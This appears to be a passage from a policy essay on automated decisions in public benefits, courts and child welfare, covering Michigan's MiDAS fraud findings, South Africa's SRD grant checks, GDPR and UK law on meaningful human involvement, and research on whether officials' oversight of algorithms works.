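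The software then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. People had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. If a person did not appeal, MiDAS demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, then took tax refunds and then wages. The lead plaintiff was billed $34,475, of which $28,380 was penalty, because of an unanswered questionnaire that the agency had posted to an online account ten months after the benefits ended.

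After a lawsuit, the agency re-examined the cases that people had not appealed. The figures come from the State of Michigan's account of that review.

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases without an appeal | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Only 4,955 other cases had gone through appeals, about 7% of the total. The review reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed, or nearly nine for every case that had gone to appeal. A reversed fraud finding doesn't always mean the person was entitled to the money, but it does remove the accusation and the penalty. (The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.)

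Although so few people appealed fraud findings, the backlog of all the agency's appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). The audit also found that judges had sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud. A manager who had looked at those results could have guessed that something was wrong with the decisions nobody appealed.

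Investigators may have helped lower the error rate in the second row of the table, but they also received different cases, so the table doesn't show that they halved it. Staff who made fraud findings applied the same logic trees as the software, so they could easily repeat its mistakes. In an interim count of cases with some staff involvement, the State of Michigan (2017) said that 72% of reversals involved wages the agency had averaged. Spreading three months' pay evenly over every week can make someone who worked for one month and then claimed benefits look as if they earned wages throughout.

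The agency's consultants had recommended that the software only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, and the consultants also wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". Because disagreeing would have taken extra work, examiners might have caught fewer mistakes than the plan suggests.

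Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later banned findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. According to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), the state agreed to refund $20.8 million. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), a court approved a $20 million class action settlement in January 2024 to compensate about 3,000 people. The class could include only people from whom the agency first took money on or after March 9, 2015, which excluded many others who had lost money earlier (State of Michigan, 2022).

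### Reviewing every refusal

One remedy is to have an official review every refusal, whether or not the person appeals. Its value depends mainly on how many refusals are wrong. In the next example, a model refuses 1,000 claims, of which 100 deserved an award. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful refusals they see, but also 10% of the correct ones. People who were correctly refused appeal a third as often as people who were wrongly refused.

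| Design | Files read | Wrongful refusals left | New wrong awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal only, 30% of the wrongly refused appeal | 120 | 76 | 9 |
| Appeal with help, 60% of the wrongly refused appeal | 240 | 52 | 18 |
| Automatic review of every refusal | 1,000 | 20 | 90 |

Automatic review leaves by far the fewest wrongful refusals. But because most refusals were right, reviewers have many chances to reverse a correct one. Automatic review leaves 32 fewer wrongful refusals than helping people appeal, but 72 more wrong awards. Ignoring the cost of staff, it is better only if a wrongful refusal is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrong award. A wrongful refusal may well be that much worse when the applicant is disabled and has no other income.

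If 700 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, as in Michigan, the same reviewers would correct 560 of them and add only 30 wrong awards. An agency can estimate how many of its refusals are wrong by having officials carefully re-decide a few hundred randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed.

Courts decide some appeals afresh and in others overturn only clear errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest choosing between these standards of review according to whether people or the model are better at the question. Reversing only clear errors would prevent many of the 90 wrong awards but would miss some wrongful refusals.

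An automatic review may also be less effective than assumed in the table, because the reviewer sees only what is already in the file. The State of Michigan noted that people who appeal often provide facts that the agency didn't have. Reviewers should therefore contact the claimant before they confirm a refusal. The review also needs to happen before the refusal takes effect. Michigan's review came after the agency had taken people's tax refunds and wages.

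### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

An appeal also does little good if the reviewer may not consider anything new. In May 2020, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month, for working-age adults with little or no income. The High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes the vetting. People could apply only online. Software checked their names against government records, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checked with their banks how much money had come in. Anyone who received more than R624 in a month did not qualify, and the bank check prevailed if the records disagreed with it.

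The bank check counted every deposit as income, including loans and money that someone was holding for a relative. Both sides accepted that the government's records were often out of date. Applicants could appeal to a tribunal within 90 days, but they could not submit evidence that they had left out of the original application. An applicant who was refused because of a deposit could not then submit a letter showing that it was a loan.

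The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged these rules. The National Treasury replied that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, that no other method showed people's income as reliably, and that a wider appeal process could correct mistaken refusals. In January 2025, the High Court agreed that safeguards were necessary but found these unreasonable. It declared the record checks, the bank checks, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. The state had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow, but the judge thought even a wider one would take too long for people who need the money to eat.

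The court also concluded that the government was using the checks to limit the number of people it had to pay. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the drop does not measure the software's mistakes. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley reads the judgment as requiring caution and monitoring rather than banning automated decisions.

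The government appealed. At the hearing in August 2026, the challengers said that 99% of the grant's appeals fail, which they called a sign that the system was broken (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). Simple arithmetic supports them. If only one refusal in ten were wrong, and people who appealed had no better cases than anyone else, reviewers who caught 80% of the mistakes would allow about 8% of appeals, well above the 1% implied by the challengers' figure.

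The government told the judges that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by November 25, 2026, when about eight million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

The agency receives millions of applications, so it could hardly have an official read every refusal. It could first ask applicants to explain any deposit that would disqualify them, and accept the answer when the amount is small. Officials would then need to see only the cases with a doubtful explanation or no reply. The people who do not reply are the ones an official most needs to contact, yet Michigan's software treated them as guilty.

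## Giving the official real power to decide

Michigan's software issued fraud findings without anyone reading the files. An agency can avoid that by having an official sign each decision, which may also exempt the decision from the legal rules on automation. But an official with a few minutes per case and no way to check the data may sign whatever the software outputs. Courts and agencies therefore need a way to tell whether the official is really deciding.

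### When the law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply, for example where national law authorises such decisions and protects the people concerned. If any human involvement were enough to escape the rule, an agency could avoid it by having a clerk approve every automated refusal. European regulators have therefore advised that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (reported in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

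In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed a less obvious way around the rule. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't have got an explanation from either company, because the bank hadn't calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

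The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency that buys a risk score from a supplier. The court didn't say how heavily officials may rely on a score before it counts as the decision, and how often they agree with the score is poor evidence of reliance. In Dane County, the commissioner's decision matched the PSA's recommendation almost as often when the commissioner couldn't see it, so reliance didn't explain most of the agreement. An agency that wants to know how much its officials rely on a score has to compare their decisions with and without it.

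The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision results from profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). After a significant solely automated decision, the agency must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a disability benefits agency has less freedom to automate than most.

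The Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision that takes effect on Friday unless someone objects would not count as entirely automated, even if nobody looked at it. In a benefits office, the same decision probably would, because an unused opportunity to object is hardly meaningful involvement.

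Parliament did not define "meaningful", though a minister may specify by regulations which cases qualify. The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March, and in November it still described its guidance as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the requirement as a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change it. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) adds that human review should be timely and competent. An official with full authority could still fail on competence, for instance because nobody has explained what the score leaves out.

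### The duty to find out whether the tool works

A UK agency whose officials are meaningfully involved in a decision is not subject to the rules on automated decisions, but it still has to act rationally. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies a principle from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s. An education minister had ordered a council to go ahead with a school reform because he doubted that the council could select pupils for its grammar schools in time without teachers' help, but he hadn't found out whether it could. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

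Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation should check whether the system is suitable and reliable. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model that its supplier tested five years ago on working-age claimants, and most of the agency's current claimants are pensioners. Even an examiner who reads every file carefully won't discover that the model was never tested on pensioners. A duty to check suits this problem because it falls on the authority, which can order a test.

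The duty is fairly weak, however, because the authority chooses what to investigate and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient and suggests more searching review where AI threatens important rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, since information about the system becomes more central as reliance on it grows. That argument may work against an agency that never tested its model. It would help a claimant less if the agency had run one poor test, because the claimant would have to show that no reasonable agency could have been satisfied with that test.

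Courts may already expect more in some settings. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a case, unrelated to AI, which suggests that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in certain immigration detention decisions than lawyers had thought. On asylum, Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the lack of an adequate assessment of how the tools affect decision quality. If a court accepted both that criticism and Huq's argument, an official's signature wouldn't make up for the missing assessment.

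### Rules on the design of the human role

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also covers how suppliers build high-risk systems, which include many used by courts, police and benefits agencies. The people overseeing these systems must be able to understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Under a separate article, the agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and courts, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agency buying a system now will probably still be using it when the duties take effect, so it has good reason to put these requirements in the contract.

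Canada's federal directive, in the 2021 wording that Green quotes, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high or very high, with "specific human intervention points" along the way. In the United States, constitutional due process generally entitles people to notice of a benefits decision, the reasons for it and a hearing before a human officer. But Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) warn that hearing officers often defer to the algorithm, in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. Some officers have little choice, because the algorithm has replaced the criteria they would otherwise have applied.

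### State v. Loomis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the judge considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts new arrests. The company that made it kept the formula secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS as long as they exercised their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool with each score. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence regardless".

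Green finds a contradiction here. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may only support sentences that judges would have imposed anyway.

The court's position is a little more defensible than that. A court can consistently let a score tip a borderline case in combination with other facts, while forbidding a prison sentence justified by the score alone. On that reading, though, it doesn't matter whether Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score, and the judge may not have known. In Green and Chen's later experiment, people gave risk more weight after seeing a score and didn't seem to notice. An appeal court that wants to know what a judge would have done without COMPAS needs a provisional sentence that the judge wrote down before seeing the score.

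The list of concerns is also of limited use because it doesn't show how much to adjust a score. Suppose it includes a warning that the tool may overstate the risk of minority defendants, and a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10. The judge doesn't know whether to treat the 8 as a 7 or a 4. Judges might ignore either the warning or the score, and they would be exercising discretion in both cases. A table showing how often defendants in each group reoffended at each score would give them a basis for adjusting it.

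### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues against depending on any of them.

1. Governments allow algorithms into serious decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can catch errors and biases, and make exceptions for cases that the algorithm's rules don't fit.
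3. Most research finds that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable without making them safe.
5. It also shifts blame from the leaders and suppliers responsible for the algorithm to the staff who use it.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Besides the experiments and bail studies already described, Green cites police in London who judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Green also sees a mismatch in agencies adopting algorithms because they predict better than staff, then asking the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes.

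But some of those mistakes are easy to find. An examiner who predicts worse than the model can still notice that it used another person's medical record. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors, and the Colorado trial, published later, suggests that a score can help child-protection teams who are free to disregard it. So step 3 is too strong as a general claim, although it fits the bail judges described earlier.

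That exception doesn't justify the policies, because they apply to bail judges and screeners alike. A legislature that requires human oversight everywhere assumes that it works everywhere. Green's practical conclusion holds as long as oversight often fails and nobody can tell where without checking.

Step 4 rests on examples, chiefly *Loomis*, rather than a comparison of places with and without oversight rules. Nobody has shown how many flawed tools governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise a human overseer. Green also says that if the Wisconsin court wouldn't allow COMPAS without oversight, there was scant evidence for allowing it with oversight. That would go too far as a general rule, because the model in the bird-picture experiment was less accurate than people but still improved their answers. A tool that is unfit to make a decision can still be useful to the person making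 it, but an agency has to show that it is, and the Wisconsin court didn't ask for such evidence.

The examples for step 5 are more persuasive. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed the investigators and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Green accepts that the investigators did poor work, but the chief had chosen to give them a tool that, by his own admission, was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. An agency that describes its algorithm in both ways can take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame the caseworkers for its failures.

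### Making the agency prove its case first

Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a written justification and get it approved by the public or an elected body.

The justification would first explain why this decision should involve an algorithm. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. For other uses, the case for an algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make most decisions that follow fixed rules. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, and the algorithm should be used only where careful research shows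 that it helps them.

The agency would also need evidence that its officials can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on lay people, then testing practitioners, and continuing to monitor them after adoption. Green's model for public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology and must first publish reports that the council discusses at an open meeting. A federal agency could invite public comments and respond to them, as it already does for new regulations.

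Amsterdam's welfare pilot shows that an agency can test a tool and then drop it. Dane County's trial suggests that the evidence requirement would be hard to meet, since the trial took years and was still too small to detect a modest improvement. If every small county had to prove that its judges decide better with a tool, most could never do so. That may be acceptable, since they could keep deciding without one. Counties with the same tool could also share a trial, or start with the much cheaper test of officials described below.

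Public approval has limits too, because a council can approve a bad tool that is popular or saves money, and people on benefits are seldom well represented at council meetings. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would therefore give benefit recipients a paid, formal role with at least the power to demand information from the agency and its contractors. They add that 30 days for public comment may be too short for a system that took years to build.

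Someone must still answer for the individual decision. A person who loses a disability benefit may want an official to listen, explain the decision and correct it if it is wrong, even if a model would make slightly fewer mistakes. This is a good reason to give an official a role whether or not it improves accuracy, but only if the official has the power to change the decision. Without that power, they can't properly answer for it.

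### Conditions an agency can test

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect any "human in the loop" has, and whether there is evidence of it. If no effect is evident, they suspect "humanwashing", their term for using a nominal human role to make a system look safe. An agency can look for evidence by checking the conditions below, most of which Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend for benefits agencies. The checks are one way to measure these conditions.

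| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Information beyond the score | Officials can open the original documents and see which records the model used |
| Enough time | The daily caseload leaves time to read the files that need reading |
| Authority to depart | Officials can choose any lawful result, not just a small adjustment |
| No penalty for departing | Managers check acceptances as strictly as departures |
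| Training | Officials have practised on cases that the model got wrong |
| Test cases with known errors | Officials catch enough mistakes to outweigh the ones they introduce |
| Named responsibility | Staff know who must fix each kind of fault |

A formal statement about the human role reveals little about the conditions in which officials decide. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's public register entry for Avola, software that applies welfare law to a claimant's data. In the entry, the city stresses that the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil-society group pointed out that the entry can't show, for example, whether caseworkers are short of time or have to defend each departure from the software's result to quality-assurance staff. The city's internal assessment of the software's effect on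 fundamental rights didn't help either. When asked how it measured errors, the city answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

#### Information and time

Someone from the ombudsman's office said Avola might rely on out-of-date records. A caseworker can spot this by comparing the recorded income with the claimant's latest payslip, but not from the software's conclusion alone. This is why Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to have the raw data as well as the system's analysis of it.

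They also recommend showing staff which factors the model used, their weights and the model's confidence level, but the evidence for this is weaker. Explanations made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, and Green cites research in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting its errors. An agency with a limited budget should first give officials easy access to the original documents, and test explanations before paying for them.

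Before an agency buys a model, it can estimate whether officials will have enough time to review the recommendations. If an examiner works seven hours a day and has 60 claims to decide, and accepting a recommendation takes two minutes while reading a file properly takes 20, the examiner can read at most 16 files. Reading those 16 and accepting the recommendations on the other 44 takes 408 of the day's 420 minutes. If the agency tells the public that an examiner reviews every claim, that is false for at least 44 of them. The agency can hire more examiners, or it can say openly that the model decides the claims they don't have time to read and follow the legal rules for automated decisions.

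Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that the cost of proper oversight will probably offset some of the savings that led the agency to adopt AI. They also suggest that when staff fall behind on decisions, the agency should consider presuming that claimants qualify. That would give managers a strong reason to keep enough staff, although some people who don't qualify would receive money in the meantime.

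#### Authority and penalties

Staff may be able to change a result only slightly. If a model sets a disabled person's home care at 20 hours a week and an assessor can adjust the figure by up to 10%, the assessor can award at most 22 hours. Someone who needs 35 would still be 13 hours short. The agency should publish any such limit so that claimants and appeal bodies don't mistake the assessor's signature for a judgement that 22 hours is enough.

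Penalties for overriding the software can be informal. If quality-assurance staff read only the decisions that override it, a cautious caseworker will learn to accept its recommendations. Reading an equal number of decisions that follow the software removes that incentive. Managers should also avoid rewarding speed, since accepting a recommendation is nearly always faster.

Demanding that officials depart from the algorithm more often would be equally wrong, because staff should often agree with a good model. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. An examiner who needs to show independence could then do so by rejecting correct recommendations. A sudden drop in the override rate is still worth investigating, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise. The model may have improved, or a new target may have left staff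 without time to disagree.

#### Test cases with known errors

The most direct way to test whether officials can catch mistakes is to mix files with known errors into their normal workload. The agency prepares files for which experts have agreed on the right answer, then attaches wrong recommendations to some and right ones to others. The errors should resemble those the model makes, such as using an old address or missing a medical letter. If the agency uses real claims, it must stop the test decisions before they reach anyone.

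Review then reduces the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s,

where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of wrong recommendations that officials catch, and s is the share of right ones that they wrongly reject. Suppose officials catch 30% of the wrong recommendations and reject 5% of the right ones. For every 1,000 claims, the results would be as follows.

| Model's error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left |
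|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |

These officials improve the results only if the model is wrong in more than about one case in seven. With a model that is wrong 2% of the time, they triple the number of errors. The agency might ask for a colleague's opinion before a departure from the model takes effect, which would add little work because departures are rare. It should also count wrong refusals and wrong awards separately, since 20 extra wrong awards may be acceptable in exchange for six fewer wrongful refusals of disability benefit.

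With 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 30% is accurate to within about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to judge a whole office but not an individual official. Officials who know about the test may read more carefully than usual, so the test will tend to overstate their usual catch rate. If they still miss most of the planted errors, the agency has found an important problem before it harms any claimant.

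The files are useful for training afterwards. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend showing staff examples of wrong outputs, though they concede that nobody yet knows which training works best. An agency can train half its staff first and see whether that half catches more errors than the rest in the next round.

### Matching blame to control

Officials can't fix a model's recurring fault one case at a time. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a model that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Individual assessors might correct it for some people and miss it for others, so someone with authority over the model should change it.

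Assessors may be the first to notice such a fault, but only if they discuss their cases with each other. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the AI Act's approach presents oversight as a matter between one person and one machine, when professionals also depend on colleagues, developers and the people affected. A tool that gives a confident answer may discourage an official from asking a colleague. Banks doesn't test this theory in an agency, but it fits the Colorado trial, in which teams discussed each family. Agencies could act on it cheaply by holding regular meetings about difficult cases and requiring developers to reply to reports of faults.

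The agency should also decide before launch who will answer for each kind of mistake. A benefits office might divide responsibility like this.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The examiner overlooked a doctor's letter in the file | The examiner |
| Examiners had seven minutes for files that take 20 to read | The manager who set the caseload |
| The model used income records that were a year old | The head of the office that supplies the records |
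| The model was less accurate for one group and nobody had tested for it | The senior official who approved it, and the supplier |

Contracts can undo the last row. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Until the law requires that, an agency can use the contract to require the supplier to disclose error rates for each group, allow independent testing and correct faults by a fixed date. If a supplier refuses, the agency's leaders will have to answer for faults they cannot see or fix, and they should think hard before asking an examiner to sign for those faults.

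## Choosing a design for a contested decision

Most of the calculations so far assume that each case has a right answer that everyone agrees on. In many public decisions, people dispute the facts, the outcome a model should predict, how to weigh the possible harms, or who may decide. A more accurate model helps with only some of these disputes, so an agency should find out which kind it faces before it chooses a design.

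### Four kinds of dispute

Some disputes are about the facts of a case. A benefits office refuses a claim because wage records show a job in March, and the claimant replies that the wages belong to someone with the same name. Better record-matching software could settle this, because evidence of the true answer exists. Other factual disputes are harder to settle. If a caller says that a father hit his child and the father denies it, a model can estimate how often similar reports prove true, but that estimate doesn't establish what this father did.

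People can also disagree about which outcome to predict. Allegheny County's tool predicts a child's removal from home, but a family might want the county to look for people whom a visit would help. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months studying a child-welfare agency in the midwestern United States, and concluded in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* that its tools should pay more attention to families' strengths and less to their deficits. Predicting removals more accurately would not address that objection. The county can check how much the choice of outcome matters by comparing the families picked out by a model of removals with those picked out by a model of hospital injuries. If the two groups are nearly the same, the county can leave the question open, but if half the families differ, someone has to choose which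 outcome to predict.

People who disagree about how to weigh harms may still agree on the risks. Two judges might accept that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing a hearing. One thinks a missed hearing is twice as bad as needless supervision, and so orders supervision when the risk is above 33%. The other thinks it is nine times as bad and orders supervision above 10%. A better model might end their disagreement about this defendant by showing that the risk is really 5% or 50%, but it can't be used to settle whose weighting is right. They will still disagree about everyone whose risk is between 10% and 33%. Even a judge who knew for certain that someone would miss a hearing would have to decide whether that justifies jail.

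Finally, people can dispute who has the right to decide. A defendant might accept that a score is accurate but object that a private company chose the cutoff instead of the legislature, and improving the score would not address that objection.

Solove and Matsumi make a similar distinction in criminal law in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024). Whether someone committed a crime can have a correct answer, but the proper length of a sentence need not have one, because it depends on what punishment is for. The sentence also affects whether the person reoffends, so the risk a model estimates beforehand is not a fixed fact about the defendant.

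### Whether a person should decide

Solove and Matsumi criticise the popular arguments that people decide so badly that machines would do better, and that people and machines decide better together. They argue that machines give more weight to whatever an agency can count, and that officials then rely too heavily on those factors and neglect the moral questions. They leave open the possibility that people and machines can work together, but say that nobody has a good method for combining them.

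The Colorado child-protection trial is hard to reconcile with Solove and Matsumi's view. The score seems to have let teams pay more attention to what the caller had said, the opposite of what they fear. But those teams received no recommendation and discussed every family, so the trial may be an example of the missing method for combining human judgment with an algorithm.

Other scholars value consistency over discretion. Solove and Matsumi quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that algorithms can remove "noise", the unwanted variation that gives two people with the same claim different answers. This argument is strong when a benefit has fixed rules, but it has limits. South Africa's bank check consistently counted every applicant's loans as income, which excluded people who had nothing to live on.

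Solove and Matsumi add that inconsistency can limit the harm done by bias. If ten examiners each handle 100 claims based on back pain and one refuses them all out of prejudice, that examiner harms at most 100 people. A model with the same bias could refuse all 1,000. The model's consistency is worth this risk only if someone audits its decisions. An audit should find the bias quickly, and one change could fix it, whereas the examiner might carry on for years.

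Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), asks whether people should have a general right to a decision by a person. Huq considers four possible grounds: accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about an individual, and wider effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right, and tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Huq uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. The tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards, and Huq also wants the law to spell out what due process, privacy and equality require of it. Huq would still keep machines out of decisions where there is too little data, no measurable outcome, or an ethical question to settle.

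Huq's example of Flint, Michigan, is one test of the proposal. The city had a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes, but under pressure from the community it went back to having people choose where to look, which found far fewer. A pipe is either defective or not, so on accuracy alone the city should have kept the model. But residents could reasonably have objected if, for instance, they wanted the city to check every street instead of the likeliest ones. A better model would not have settled that dispute, because it would have been about the city's aim.

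The other example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. A better system would make fewer such mistakes, but the people it wrongly flagged would still need someone with the power to correct them. Huq suggests asking when a person should get involved rather than whether one should. Human review before the refusal took effect could have spared Taylor the harm, even if a machine had made the first decision.

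Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be people who could themselves be judged. Software can't meet this condition because, unlike a juror, it could never become a defendant. Their argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate than machines, because they expect machines to improve. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that the possibility of being judged encourages mercy, which they think nobody can automate even in principle. They would keep some judgements with people even if machines produced better results by every measure.

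Sentencing decisions in Virginia both support this argument and raise a problem for it. Judges' leniency towards young defendants looks like the mercy Henderson and Brennan-Marquez have in mind. But among defendants with no recommendation for leniency, judges were harsher with Black defendants than with similar white defendants. Perhaps judges find it easier to imagine themselves in the place of some defendants than of others.

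In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal serves deeper aims, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. Whether they could depends on the aim. If it is equal treatment, a carefully audited rule might do better than Virginia's judges did. If the aim is for the people who hand out punishment to be bound by the same law, it is hard to see what could replace a human judge.

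These arguments are strongest on different kinds of dispute, so they conflict less than they seem to. Sunstein and Huq have the better case when the dispute is about facts, Solove and Matsumi when it is about weighing harms, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson when it is about who may decide. An agency can therefore use a model to estimate a fact and leave the judgement to a person.

### What people find fair

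In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate the fairness of decision procedures from 1 to 7. The decisions were whether police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, whom a school should admit, and where refugees should live. Each participant read about one procedure, applied to all three decisions.

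| Procedure | Policing | School admissions | Placing refugees | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person uses the model and always does their own analysis | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Person alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Person usually relies on the model alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Model alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

The largest difference, between the top and bottom rows, is only about a third of a standard deviation, and every procedure scored above the middle of the scale. In policing, an officer alone seemed no fairer to participants than the model alone. Participants liked the top procedure partly because they expected it to be more accurate, but expected accuracy did not explain why they disliked the model alone. Participants rated imaginary decisions online, so someone who has just lost a benefit might answer differently.

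Across the three settings, people rated an official who usually relies on the model about as highly as one who works without it. A later paper, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), reports two experiments with 7,651 people on sentencing, bail and arbitration. People thought an algorithm alone was less fair than a human judge, but the gap disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only shrank. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), which reports a smaller experiment with 264 people, also found that people saw joint decisions as about as fair as human ones. Public approval is therefore poor evidence that an official's review is real, because people can approve of a token review too.

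An agency can also make automated decisions seem fairer by explaining them. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany decisions about refugee transfers, daycare places and university admissions. Some participants saw no reasons, some saw only a reference to "applicable regulations" or a general rule, and others saw how the rule applied to the applicant or what would have changed the result. Reasons specific to the applicant largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that a hearing and a more understandable decision also narrowed the gap. Specific reasons are worth giving whether a person or a machine decides, because they help people spot mistakes. Agencies still need to check accuracy, since a wrong decision can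 come with a clear explanation.

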